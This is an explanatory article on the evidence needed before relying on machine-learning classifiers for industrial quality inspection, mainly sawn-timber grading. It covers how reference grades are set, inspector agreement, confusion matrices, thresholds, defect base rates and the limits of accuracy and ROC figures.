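# Machine-learning classifiers in industrial quality inspection: the evidence needed before relying on one

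## What an inspection classifier decides and what it means to rely on it

In manufacturing, quality inspection means that a person or machine compares a product with its specification and accepts, rejects or grades it. Many factories now do part of this work with a classifier, a computer program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories. A machine-learning classifier learns to sort from examples that people have already graded, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Relying on such a classifier means letting its output determine, wholly or partly, what happens to the product next.

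Sawn timber is a useful example because no two boards are alike, which makes fixed rules hard to write, and the grade determines the price. In a review of the research literature, *Computer Vision, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning for Wood and Timber Products*, Goycochea Casas, Ismail and Leite (2026) report that prices often differ by more than 50% between lumber grades. A mill can therefore calculate how much money a wrong grade costs.

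### From the camera to the sorted board

On a typical line, a conveyor carries the product past lamps and one or more cameras. Some lines also use X-rays, or lasers to measure shape. Software crops each image to the product and corrects its contrast, and the classifier computes a score for each possible grade. A controller then turns the scores into a signal that opens a gate, drops the product into a bin or sounds an alarm. A fault in any of these parts, such as a failed lamp or a badly trained model, can cause a sorting error, so a test has to cover the whole installation.

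Rehnbäck (2025), in *Medical segmentation methods in wood panel defect detection*, describes manual inspection at Maler Oy, a Finnish maker of painted wood panels. One worker sits at the end of a painting line that runs at up to about 100 metres a minute, mainly to stack panels for packaging. Checking the panels comes second, and because a panel can be many metres long, the worker rejects only those with the most noticeable defects. Rehnbäck proposes automating the inspection in two stages. First, a neural network labels every pixel of a photograph as plain wood, knot, crack, resin pocket or some other feature. Rehnbäck collected and hand-marked more than 6,200 images to train and test it. Ordinary program code then measures the outlines and compares them with the company's published quality card.

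Other systems go from image to grade in one step. This matters to whoever has to vouch for the result, because separate stages let an engineer trace a wrong grade to an overlooked knot or a badly written rule. The engineer can also apply a customer's new knot limit by editing a number. A one-step classifier provides only the grade to check, and a new limit means regrading the examples and training again.

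### How a classifier learns

Training starts with a set of images and a reference grade for each, which is the grade the developers treat as correct when they evaluate the classifier. A neural network computes its scores from the pixel values and a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. A formula measures how far the scores are from the reference grade, and the training program shifts each weight slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this over the whole set many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to knots, so the network ends up using whatever pixel patterns go with the grades, which could include the lighting on the day someone photographed the worst boards.

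The use of networks of this kind, with many layers of weights, is called deep learning. In *Recent Advances in Wood Surface Defect Inspection using Deep Learning (2021-2025)*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) contrast it with an older approach in which an engineer chooses measurements, such as statistics of colour or texture, and a simpler classifier uses them to sort the boards. The older approach depends on the engineer's skill, and its performance drops when the species, surface or lighting changes. Fang and colleagues group the newer networks by whether they output one label for the whole image (classification), boxes around individual defects (detection, usually with a YOLO or R-CNN network), or a map of every pixel (segmentation, as in Rehnbäck's design).

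Developers split their graded images into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidate models and settings on the validation set, and keep the test set back to score the final choice once. They hold images back because a network with enough weights can more or less memorise its training images, and a high score on those images is then a poor guide to how well it will grade new boards.

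### Automated grading in sawmills today

Mills graded lumber by machine long before they had machine-learning classifiers. According to *Machine grading of lumber*, a report in the US Forest Service's research collection, commercial operations in North America have graded lumber this way since before 1963. By 2017 enough Swedish mills had automatic grading systems for the research institute RISE to study them at many sites. RISE's *Automatic grading 2022*, which announces a follow-up, reports that the systems performed as expected, with some room for improvement.

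Learned classifiers are now coming into use on similar production lines. Spessert, chief inspector of the US National Hardwood Lumber Association, writes in *Rules Corner* that image-based AI grading is already in use in "many hardwood operations". Hancock Lumber, a US producer of eastern white pine boards, has installed a new grading scanner and plans to equip two more mills in 2027. *Chinese Researchers Use AI to Build Advanced Timber Grading Systems* (Wood Central, 2025) describes a structural timber line, built by researchers in China, that combines machine vision with moisture and stress measurements and was certified under the Japanese Agricultural Standard in 2023.

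The scanner that the Swedish forestry group Södra chose for its Värö sawmill inspects all four sides of up to 240 boards a minute, according to Wood Central's *Södra Roll Outs World-First AI Scanner to Sort Timber from Waste* (2025). It also uses AI to fill in the parts of each image that the conveyor chains hide. The filled-in parts are estimates of the wood surface, so a test of such a machine should include boards with defects where the chains run.

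There does not seem to be a published count of mills that grade with learned classifiers. Timber Processing's *Survey Says* is based on May 2026 responses from companies operating about 130 US sawmills. It reports that 18% of respondents planned to invest in AI-related technology, but that category is much wider than grading, and not all of those plans may lead to installations.

The research literature gives a clearer view of the kinds of model, though it doesn't directly show what mills use. Goycochea Casas and colleagues sorted 1,019 papers going back to 1983 and classed 26.4% of them as deep learning. Among papers from 2023 onwards, the share was 48.8%. These shares are approximate because the papers were sorted by keyword, and the method labels were correct for about 80% of a sample of 97 papers, but the share of deep learning has almost certainly risen.

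### A pine mill in Brazil

Most industrial data sets stay private, but Vieira (2016) made one available for consultation and described it in detail in *Image processing through machine learning for wood quality classification*, a doctoral thesis at São Paulo State University. Vieira worked at a medium-sized sawmill in the Itapeva region of São Paulo state, which cuts *Pinus elliottii* boards for buyers in Brazil and abroad. Vieira wanted to compare deep learning with older methods on a real grading task, using equipment a small mill could afford.

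The mill sorts boards into three grades. Grade A has no defects. Grade B allows small defects, mostly knots under 50 mm. Grade C takes boards with larger knots, groups of knots or exposed pith (the core of the tree). Boards with exposed pith tend to twist as they dry, so the mill pulls them out for slower drying. Vieira also lists finer subclasses, which put blue stain in C and divide unexposed pith between B and C using a threshold of 150 mm long and 2 mm wide.

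Vieira set up a 1.3-megapixel webcam on a stand beside the visual grading area, 400 mm from the wood, with a household fluorescent bulb for light. Daylight also reached the stand, and the bulb was switched off when the daylight grew too strong around noon. Of the 640 images taken, Vieira discarded those with blur or too much light and kept 374. The mill's own graders assigned the grades, giving 144 images of A, 177 of B and 53 of C.

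Two features of this collection limit what it can show about production. Each image covers about 400 mm of one face of a 6 m board, or one fifteenth of its length. A stretch of clear wood can belong to a board with a fist-sized knot two metres further along, so a correct grade for the image may be wrong for the board. Vieira also excluded 266 images, more than 40% of the total. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but a production line has to sort every board, including those with blurred images. The better models in the thesis graded over 80% of their test images correctly, but those images had already passed a check for sharpness and exposure.

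### Misses, false rejects and the threshold

Vieira also prepared a simpler version of the task for buyers who want only clear wood. Grade A counts as approved, and grades B and C as not approved. The classifier can then make two kinds of error. A miss is a defective part that the classifier accepts, here a B or C board approved as grade A. A false reject is a good part that the classifier rejects.

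With three grades, an upgrade error gives a board a better grade than its reference grade, and a downgrade error gives it a worse one. An upgrade error usually hurts the customer, who pays for clear wood and gets a board with a knot. A downgrade error hurts the mill, which sells good wood for less than it is worth. Selling a C board as A is usually a worse mistake than selling a B board as A. Merging B and C into "not approved" hides any confusion between them. If the classifier grades a C board with exposed pith as B, the board is "not approved" either way, but the mill still needs to know the difference because only one of the two grades should go to slow drying.

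In the two-outcome version, the balance between misses and false rejects depends on the decision threshold, the score at which the classifier switches from accepting a part to rejecting it. Suppose scores run from 0 for surely clear to 1 for surely defective. A sound board with dark grain scores 0.4, and a board with a pale knot near its edge scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, which makes one miss. A threshold of 0.25 rejects both, which makes one false reject. No threshold gets both boards right; only a better classifier or a better image could do that. The mill can still choose which mistake it would rather make, and it can change the threshold later without retraining the classifier. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, a miss rate quoted without its threshold, or without the matching false-reject rate, is close to useless.

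### Three degrees of reliance

How much a given error rate matters depends on who acts on the classifier's output. Reliance is lightest when the classifier advises and a person decides. Vision Systems Design's *Durgin and Crowell Lumber Company Inspects Surface Defects in Wood Paneling* describes a system in which cameras photograph boards just after they leave the moulder, the machine that cuts their profile, and staff review the images and decide whether to stop the line. The research team featured in Mississippi State University's *MSU researchers use AI to better evaluate lumber* also intends its software as an additional tool for graders, not a replacement. The evidence needed for this kind of use is a comparison of people's decisions with and without the classifier's advice. Even a fairly accurate classifier can make those decisions worse if its false alarms lead staff to ignore it,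 or if staff stop checking boards that it passes with high confidence.

In screening, the classifier sorts every part, and people re-inspect one of the streams, commonly the rejects. Suppose 500 of 10,000 boards are defective, and the classifier misses 4% of the defective boards and falsely rejects 6% of the good ones. It accepts 20 defective boards, which nobody checks again. It rejects 480 defective and 570 good boards, so the inspectors check 1,050 boards instead of 10,000. They can recover the good boards, but if they also accept one in twenty of the defective ones, another 24 defective boards leave the mill, more than the classifier missed. Evidence for screening therefore has to include a well-measured miss rate, the number of parts to re-inspect, and the inspectors' accuracy.

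When the classifier decides alone, every error takes effect. At 240 boards a minute, an error rate of 1% means 144 wrongly graded boards an hour, and no grader could recheck every board at that pace. The mill therefore needs reliable error rates in both directions, measured on boards as they appear on the line, including those with blurred images. It also needs a way to detect declining performance, because there is no inspector downstream to report it.

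A plant can also move from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding that it should. If a worker like the one at the end of Maler's painting line were formally responsible for confirming a classifier's passes while stacking panels at 100 metres a minute, the classifier would in practice be deciding alone. The evidence should match what people on the line have time to do, even if the procedure manual assigns them more.

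### A claim that a test can refute

A mill cannot test the claim that a classifier is 95% accurate until the claim specifies which boards, what setting and which kind of error it covers. Fang and colleagues found many studies with average recognition rates above 90% on the researchers' own image collections, which ranged from 310 to about 5,000 images, but still judged the studies' practical use in industry to be significantly limited.

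A testable claim specifies the product, the line, the threshold, the largest error rate the plant will tolerate and the test's confidence level. For the Brazilian mill, the claim might be that on this grading line, for *Pinus elliottii* boards 6 m long and 150 mm wide, with the threshold at 0.25, the classifier approves at most 2% of the boards whose reference grade is B or C, with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true miss rate were above 2%, a test of this design would wrongly pass the classifier no more than one time in twenty. The claim also needs a limit on false rejects, because a classifier that rejected every board would meet the 2% limit.

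Naming the product and the line matters. According to RISE, every Swedish sawmill has its own sorting rules, so a classifier that grades well at one mill may apply the wrong rules at another.

The timber trade already makes some use of bounded claims. The Sales Code of the National Hardwood Lumber Association, as Spessert summarises it, requires at least 80% of the lumber to be on grade and limits the error in money value to 4%. A buyer can check a load against those limits, but the result doesn't establish how a grading system will perform next month. Approvals of grading machines come closer to addressing future performance. The American Lumber Standard Committee's 1995 approval of an X-ray lumber gauge held only if mills controlled the moisture content of the wood, applied visual limits on the slope of the grain unless they used another method to evaluate it, and worked under an accredited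 agency's quality control, with intensive sampling for short production runs.

Every number in such a claim measures disagreement with the reference grade. At the Brazilian mill, the reference grades were the opinions of the same workers whose visual grading the classifier was meant to replace.

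## How the correct grade is established

Roder, Rossi and Affonso (2015), in *Comparação de técnicas de aprendizado de máquina para a classificação da qualidade*, trained three kinds of classifier on what appear to be the same 374 images from the Brazilian mill. The best reached an accuracy of 83.6%, meaning it matched the grade a person had given on that share of the test images. Roder and colleagues say the grades follow a standard proposed by experts, but don't say how many people applied it or how often they agreed. The other 16.4% could be mistakes by the classifier, mistakes by the graders, or boards on which two careful people would differ.

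The same doubt applies to any accuracy figure. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* points out that the standard theory of classification assumes the reference contains no errors, and unexpected errors in it cause difficulties.

### Ways of setting a reference grade

The cheapest reference is one grader's judgement, which reflects that person's habits and lapses. Lycken (2006), in *Appearance Grading of Sawn Timber*, a doctoral thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, describes how graders tend to compare a board with its neighbours and aim for the usual mix of grades. A mediocre board may therefore get a higher grade in a poor batch.

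A panel catches some of the lapses. For a test at a Swedish sawmill in 2003, the mill's head grader, another grader, the maker of the grading system and the test leader examined about 400 boards together and agreed unanimously on each grade. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions, because the others may have deferred to the head grader and the maker had an interest in the result. It is safer for panel members to grade alone first and then discuss the items they graded differently, a step known as adjudication. Grading alone first also leaves a record of how much they disagreed.

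Some trades have a master inspector, whose judgement settles disputes. Under NIST's *American Softwood Lumber Standard* (2025), an accredited agency reinspects disputed lumber, and an item in a shipment keeps its invoiced grade if at least 95% of it is of that grade or better. This rule works for settling a bill but is less useful for scoring a classifier, because it counts a board that deserved a higher grade as correct.

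Physical measurement relies less on opinion. Kline, Araman and Surak (2001), in *Evaluation of an Automated Hardwood Lumber Grading System*, mapped every defect on 89 red oak boards by hand, and software then applied the grading rules of the National Hardwood Lumber Association (NHLA) to the maps. An NHLA inspector also graded the boards. The two references differed by 4.4% in total value, slightly more than the 4% error the association allows. The inspector later changed the grade of 8 boards, mainly after accounting for sideways bend more exactly. Measurement also needs conventions, because according to Lycken the size of a knot can vary by more than 10% depending on whether one measures along the board or along the knot, or calculates a diameter from the area.

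When a grade represents strength, a laboratory can check it by loading the wood. Sousa, Branco and Lourenço (2013), in *Effectiveness and subjectivity of visual inspection*, tested boards sawn from chestnut beams more than a century old. Inspectors sorted 154 short segments into four classes, and the laboratory measured the stiffness of every segment and the bending strength of 52. The more experienced inspectors matched the stiffness class on 59% of segments and the less experienced on 54%. However, the timber was much stiffer than the values in the grading standard. When the researchers redrew the class limits to suit it, agreement fell to 42% and 38%, although the inspections and measurements were the same. The correct grade therefore depends on where someone sets the class limits, even when it is based on measurement. Testing to breaking point also destroys the product, which keeps samples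 small.

### An agreement study, step by step

A plant can measure how reproducible its grades are before it trains a classifier. Suppose a mill picks 200 boards, including many borderline ones, and labels them with codes that don't reveal earlier grades. Three inspectors separately accept or reject each board, working at normal speed and in normal light. A week later they grade the same boards again in a different order, without seeing their first results. The order is changed because inspectors tend to compare each board with its neighbours.

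The mill first compares each inspector's two passes. Say inspector 1 repeats the same decision on 184 boards (92%) and inspector 2 on 176 (88%). It then compares the inspectors with each other, pair by pair. On the first pass, inspectors 1 and 2 agree on 170 boards:

| | Inspector 2 accepts | Inspector 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspector 1 accepts | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Inspector 1 rejects | 20 | 20 | 40 |
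| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

When the two inspectors grade the same boards twice, one contradicts their first grade on 8% of boards and the other on 12%, or 10% on average. If the two passes are independent judgements, that inconsistency alone would make the inspectors disagree with each other on about 10% of boards. They disagree on 15%, so about 5 percentage points come from applying different standards. A clearer rule could remove those 5 points, but reducing the other 10 requires better light, more time or several opinions per board.

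Agreement of 85% sounds high, but two inspectors who accept most boards will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Inspector 1 accepts 80% of the boards and inspector 2 accepts 85%. If their decisions were independent, both would accept 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the boards and both would reject 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so they would agree on 0.71 by chance. Their observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is modest because, as the table shows, both inspectors rejected only 20 of the 50 boards that at least one of them rejected.

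Kappa also depends on the mix of parts. If both inspectors had accepted half the boards, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70, so the figure is hard to interpret without the table of the inspectors' decisions. Weighted kappa, a variant for ordered grades, penalises confusing A with C more than confusing A with B. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two inspectors.

Manufacturers use an attribute agreement analysis to check how reliably inspectors grade parts. An attribute is a category, such as pass or fail, rather than a measurement. In a common design, three inspectors judge 50 parts three times each. The analysis measures how consistent their grades are. It also compares each inspector's grades with a master grade for each part, because consistency alone doesn't reveal an inspector who makes the same mistake every time. A common rule of thumb treats a kappa, which measures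 agreement beyond chance, as good above 0.75 and poor below 0.40.

The classifier can be included in repeat grading as one more inspector, provided that each part is photographed again every time. A stored image normally gets the same score on every run, but a board that passes the camera again gets a new image with slightly different light and position. Lycken sent 20 pine boards through grading three times. The automatic system gave the same grade every time to 80% of them (16 boards) and manual grading to 90% (18 boards), but nobody checked whether those grades were correct.

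### Borderline parts and limit samples

Many disagreements occur near a grade limit. Under the NHLA rules, a board with 65% of its surface available as clear pieces is No. 2 Common, and one with 67% can be No. 1 Common. Kline and colleagues note that a quarter of an inch on one feature can decide the grade. In Lycken's example, a grader up to seven metres away has to tell a permitted 55 mm knot from a forbidden 57 mm one.

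Some surface defects may have no clear edge to measure. The defect and its surroundings are often the same material, with similar colour and texture, so the boundary is a zone rather than a line (*Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set*, 2023). Experts may agree that a defect is present and where it is, but draw its outline differently. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the distance between the centres of two outlines as well as their overlap.

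Plants keep limit samples for inspectors to compare with doubtful parts. These are parts or photographs that show the worst defect the plant will accept and the mildest it will reject. For stain or scratches, the samples may be the only definition that people can apply consistently. The customer should approve them too. A sawmill has to replace its samples from time to time because wood changes colour with age.

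Borderline parts belong in the test set, even though leaving them out makes the reference look more reliable. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees independently graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, then met to resolve their differences. The panel placed 23 in an indeterminate grade. On the simpler choice between diseased and healthy, agreement before the meeting (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.381 for all 50 images and 0.517 for the 27 clearer ones. A mill has to grade unclear boards in production, so it should mark them as borderline in the test set and report results with and without them.

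### How often inspectors agree

In Lycken's test, manual graders working at production speed matched the panel on 31% to 61% of boards, depending on the run and the type of board. The criterion was strict, since a board also counted as wrong if the grader left it longer than the panel would have. In the red oak study by Kline and colleagues, the mills' line graders matched the grade from the hand-drawn maps on 43 of 89 boards, or 48%. When they erred, they tended to grade too high, and the lumber's value based on their grades was 20% above the NHLA inspector's figure. They had graded the boards before the researchers planed them, which may explain part of the gap.

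Experts can also disagree with each other. Sousa and colleagues cite a 1995 thesis by Grönlund in which two expert inspectors, using four grades, agreed on only 60% of boards. In their own study, inspectors at three levels of experience graded seven segments of a single board, all of which had tested in the top stiffness class. Average accuracy was 86% for the most experienced group, 68% for the middle group and 19% for the least experienced, and three of the segments received every possible grade. The inspectors also measured the larger diameter of one knot. Their measurements averaged 29.9 mm, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 mm, so some inspectors would have put the knot above a 30 mm limit and others below it.

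Studies outside timber show similar problems, and graders tend to be more consistent with coarser categories. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), volunteers and a reference annotator sorted camera images into five classes, mostly levels of visibility. The median kappa was 0.31 between pairs of people who had labelled at least thirty of the same images. The reference annotator regraded 232 images after about three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But 89% of the images that received a visibility class both times stayed on the same side of a good/poor split. The knee X-rays show the same pattern, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.181 on the five-grade scale but 84% agreement to within one grade. If a mill's inspectors can't assign its five grades consistently, the mill may have to merge some of them before it can measure a classifier's accuracy.

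People cannot practically grade every image in a large collection twice, but they can check a sample. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) reports that three inspection experts re-marked 6,000 automatically labelled images from 29 settings in an industrial defect collection. A statistical test found no significant difference in label quality between the settings, which is reassuring but does not prove that the quality was equal.

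### What reference errors do to the score

Suppose there are two grades, the classifier is right on a share *a* of parts, and the reference is right on a share *r*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on a part because the reference is. They agree when both are right, which happens on a share *ar* of parts. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two grades they must then have picked the same wrong one. This gives

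observed agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.90, the result is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A classifier that errs on 5% of parts appears to err on 14%, and even a perfect one would score only 0.90. Each percentage point of real accuracy adds only 0.8 percentage points to the score.

If the mill knew *r*, it could work backwards to *a*. Two equally accurate graders with independent errors would agree on a share *r*² + (1 − *r*)² of parts, so the mill can estimate *r* from how often they agree. Agreement of 82% would imply that each is right 90% of the time. But graders who learned the job together probably share some mistakes, which raises their agreement and makes the estimate of *r* too high. A more direct approach is to correct the reference and score the classifier again. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes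 that developers usually see only accuracy on the original labels, though accuracy on corrected labels is the better basis for choosing a model.

Reference errors do the most damage when defects are rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for medical images in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, and the same arithmetic applies to boards. Suppose a perfect classifier inspects 10,000 boards, of which 1,000 are defective. The reference labels all the defective boards correctly but also labels 10% of the good ones defective, which adds 900 false defects. The classifier rejects only 1,000 of the 1,900 boards labelled defective, so it seems to catch 53% of defects even though it caught them all. Rechecking every part that the reference labels defective would remove most of this error, and it takes little work when there are few such parts.

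Wrong grades in the training set can also make the decision threshold unsuitable. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* shows that they move the estimated odds of a defect towards even. Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false reject, so the mill should reject any board whose odds of being defective exceed 1 to 10. If 10% of the good boards and 10% of the defective boards are graded wrongly, a model that fits these data perfectly will give even a flawless board odds of 1 to 9. The mill would reject every board until it raised the threshold.

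### When the classifier learns the grader's mistakes

Independent errors usually make a good classifier look worse than it is. Shared errors can have the opposite effect. If *b* is the share of parts on which both the classifier and the reference are wrong, then for two grades

observed agreement = *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*b*

With the earlier values of 0.95 and 0.90, if the errors are independent, *b* is 0.005 and the agreement is 0.86. If all the classifier's errors fall on parts that the reference also gets wrong, *b* rises to 0.05 and the agreement to 0.95. A classifier that copies one grader completely, including the 10% of boards that the grader gets wrong, has a true accuracy of 0.90 but scores 1.00 against that grader. A mill that chose by score would prefer it to the classifier that is right 95% of the time.

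Training on one grader's decisions and testing against the same grader makes this result more likely. Random slips are less of a concern, because they follow no pattern that a network could learn. Adding 5% random label errors to the training data of the industrial defect collection lowered average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, by only 0.006. But if a grader always overlooks resin pockets near the edge, the network can learn that pattern as readily as a correct rule.

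In an experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the apparent benefit of a classifier's advice depended on the choice of reference. They asked 51 high-school students to assess the knee X-rays with and without the advice, which came from a classifier trained on a public collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice. Measured against the new panel's grades, on the 27 clearer images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. The panel's grades were not very consistent, so the experiment can't show which reference was closer to the truth.

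The red oak study has a milder form of the problem. The same software turned both the hand-drawn maps and the automatic system's maps into grades. If the software misapplied an NHLA rule, the error would have appeared in both sets of grades and counted as agreement, while a line grader who applied the rule correctly would have been marked wrong.

The test set needs grades from people who did not grade the training set and who cannot see the classifier's output. An inspector from outside the plant is better still, since colleagues tend to share grading habits. The mill can then score the classifier against both sets of grades. A much higher score against the mill's own grades would suggest that the classifier has learned its graders' habits. Rechecking only the boards on which the grader and classifier disagree would miss the mistakes they share.

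## Error figures that show which mistakes are made

Even when the reference grades are sound, a single accuracy figure can leave out the mistakes that matter most to a mill. Vieira tested a neural network on 94 images from the Brazilian mill, of which 38 were grade A, 46 grade B and 10 grade C. The network matched the reference grade on 86.2% of the images, but it recognised none of the grade C ones.

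A confusion matrix is a table that shows which mistakes a classifier makes by counting how many items of each reference grade it assigned to each possible grade. The one below combines the results of three of Vieira's classifiers, all of which used measurements of each image's texture instead of its raw pixels. The support vector machine (SVM) separates the grades with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) gives each image the most common grade among the training images most similar to it (three in this case).

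| Reference grade | Neural network: A | B | C | SVM: A | B | C | KNN: A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (38 images) | 37 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| B (46 images) | 2 | 44 | 0 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| C (10 images) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The neural network classified 37 + 44 + 0 = 81 of the 94 test images correctly. Only 10 of the images were grade C, so a classifier that never assigned that grade could still have classified the other 84 correctly, an accuracy of 89.4%. None of the five classifiers in the thesis scored that high, and none recognised more than two of the grade C images.

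Ten images are too few to estimate a rate, but a later paper by the same team, *Deep learning for biological image classification* (Affonso, Rossi and colleagues, 2017), gives confusion matrices covering all 374 images. The four classifiers that used texture measurements had almost the same accuracy, between 80.7% and 82.1%. But of the 53 C images, the SVM classified 1 correctly, the neural network 14, KNN 24 and a decision tree 25.

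According to Affonso and colleagues, A boards need no further processing, B boards need extra work before sale, and the mill can use only small parts of C boards. A mill that mistakes a C board for a B board may therefore pay to process wood it mostly can't sell.

### Balanced accuracy and the direction of errors

Balanced accuracy gives each grade the same weight, however few examples it has. For the neural network it is

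(37/38 + 44/46 + 0/10) / 3 = (0.974 + 0.957 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.64

The drop from 0.86 to 0.64 is a clear warning of poor performance on at least one grade. Cohen's kappa, which Vieira also reports, is less useful here because the SVM's kappa is 0.77, good by the usual rule of thumb, even though the SVM misgraded nine of the ten C images.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way the errors go. The next table separates them, using the same 94 images.

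| | Neural network | SVM | KNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Upgrade errors | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Downgrade errors | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B or C images approved as A (of 56) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A images given a lower grade (of 38) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The neural network and KNN have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but their errors would affect a mill differently. Almost all of the neural network's errors are upgrades, including two from C to A, an error KNN doesn't make. KNN has the lowest accuracy of the three, but it also passes the fewest defective boards to a buyer of clear wood, while downgrading five good ones. Which is better depends on how much each kind of error costs the mill. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect those costs, because grading a C as A lowers it by the same amount as grading a C as B.

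### Why merging two grades gave a perfect score

On the simpler task of separating grade A from B and C combined, Vieira's neural network and KNN both graded all 94 images correctly.

Part of the improvement comes from the new definition of an error. Eight of the neural network's 13 errors were C images graded B, which count as correct in the merged test. With that change alone, the original three-grade network would score 89 out of 94, or 94.7%. The new network that Vieira trained for the two-grade task reached 100%, so it also avoided the other five errors.

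KNN's perfect score is harder to explain. In the three-grade test, KNN graded five A images as B, which means B received at least as many votes as A for each image. Merging B and C adds any C votes to the B votes, so those five images should still have been rejected. Something other than the grades, such as the images, measurements or settings, must have differed between the two tests.

The perfect scores also did not recur in the 2017 paper, where all four texture-based classifiers averaged between 92% and 94% on the merged task. The KNN matrix for all 374 images shows 22 of the 230 B and C images approved as A, a miss rate of 9.6%, and 6 of the 144 A images rejected, a false-reject rate of 4.2%.

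The merged test shows only whether a mill can sell a board as clear wood, so a mill that treats B and C boards differently still needs the three-grade result.

### How defect frequency changes the result

About 60% of Vieira's test images were B or C. Defects are much rarer on many production lines, so most of the parts a classifier rejects there may be good, even if its error rates are low.

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts, of which 1% are defective. The classifier rejects 95% of the defective parts and 2% of the good ones. It catches 95 of the 100 defective parts, so five are shipped. It also rejects 198 of the 9,900 good parts. Only 95 of the 293 rejects, or 32%, are truly defective. In general, if *p* is the share of parts that are defective, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-reject rate, then

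share of rejects that are defective = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Research papers usually call this share precision, and the detection rate recall. The same classifier gives very different results as the defect frequency changes:

| Defective parts in production | Defective parts shipped per 10,000 | Good parts rejected per 10,000 | Share of rejects truly defective |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 200 | 5% |
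| 1% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 50 | 180 | 84% |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 98% |

A developer who tests the classifier on equal numbers of good and defective parts would get the results in the last row. A plant where 1% of parts are defective would get those in the second row, and inspectors rechecking the rejected parts would find about two good parts for every defective one.

*Wood Surface Inspection Using Structural and Conditional Statistical Features* (Ünsalan, 2024) uses older methods (its newest reference dates from 2008). The study divided 744 images of wood surfaces into 24,886 small windows, 2,094 of them defective. The best classifier detected 89.1% of the defective windows and wrongly flagged 14.6% of the sound ones. Because sound windows outnumbered defective ones by about eleven to one, only about a third of the flagged windows contained a defect.

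Accuracy is also almost meaningless when defects are rare. The classifier in the worked example is 98.0% accurate at a defect rate of 1%, while a machine that accepted every part would be 99% accurate. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, made this comparison with real data from circuit-board production. An existing inspection system had flagged many good solder joints as faulty, and the researchers trained classifiers to identify these false alarms. They included a dummy model that classified every flag as a false alarm. It missed every real defect, but its accuracy was 99.2%, higher than that of four of the five trained models.

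### Why a ranking score can't replace error rates

Many inspection studies report the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of defective parts rejected against the share of good parts rejected as the decision threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means every defective part scores above every good part, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

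The area is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it depends only on the order of the scores, and two classifiers with the same area can behave quite differently in use. Take 100 defective and 100 good parts:

- Classifier X scores 90 of the defective parts above all the good ones and the other 10 below all the good ones. It can catch 90% of defects with no false rejects, but to catch 95% it would have to reject every good part.
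- Classifier Y scores all the defective parts above 90 of the good ones but below the other 10. It can catch every defect if the plant accepts a 10% false-reject rate. If the plant allows only 2%, it catches none.

X and Y both have an area under the curve of 0.90. A plant that needs to keep false rejects low would want X, and one that needs to avoid missing defects would want Y.

Real detectors show similar gaps. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from good parts and score how unusual a new part looks. On one set of production images, a detector had an average ROC area of 0.974. At the chosen threshold, it caught 70.7% of small point defects and rejected 6.8% of good images. The comparison is not exact because the area covered all types of defect and the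 detection rate covered only point defects. However, when Deng repeated the test with three divisions of the data, the detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the area changed by only about 0.006.

A threshold's actual error rate may differ from the one it was designed for. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026), a threshold designed for a 20% false-alarm rate on normal images had a 34.1% rate when the images contained added noise.

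It is more informative to fix one error rate and report the other. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the share of good parts accepted when the classifier misses 2% of the bad ones. Sui, Lichau and colleagues (2026), in *LIBAD*, a set of test images of battery electrodes, report the false-reject rate at which a detector catches 95% of defects. Their own method lowered this rate from 60.4% to 54.3%, so a plant using it at that setting would still reject more than half of its good material.

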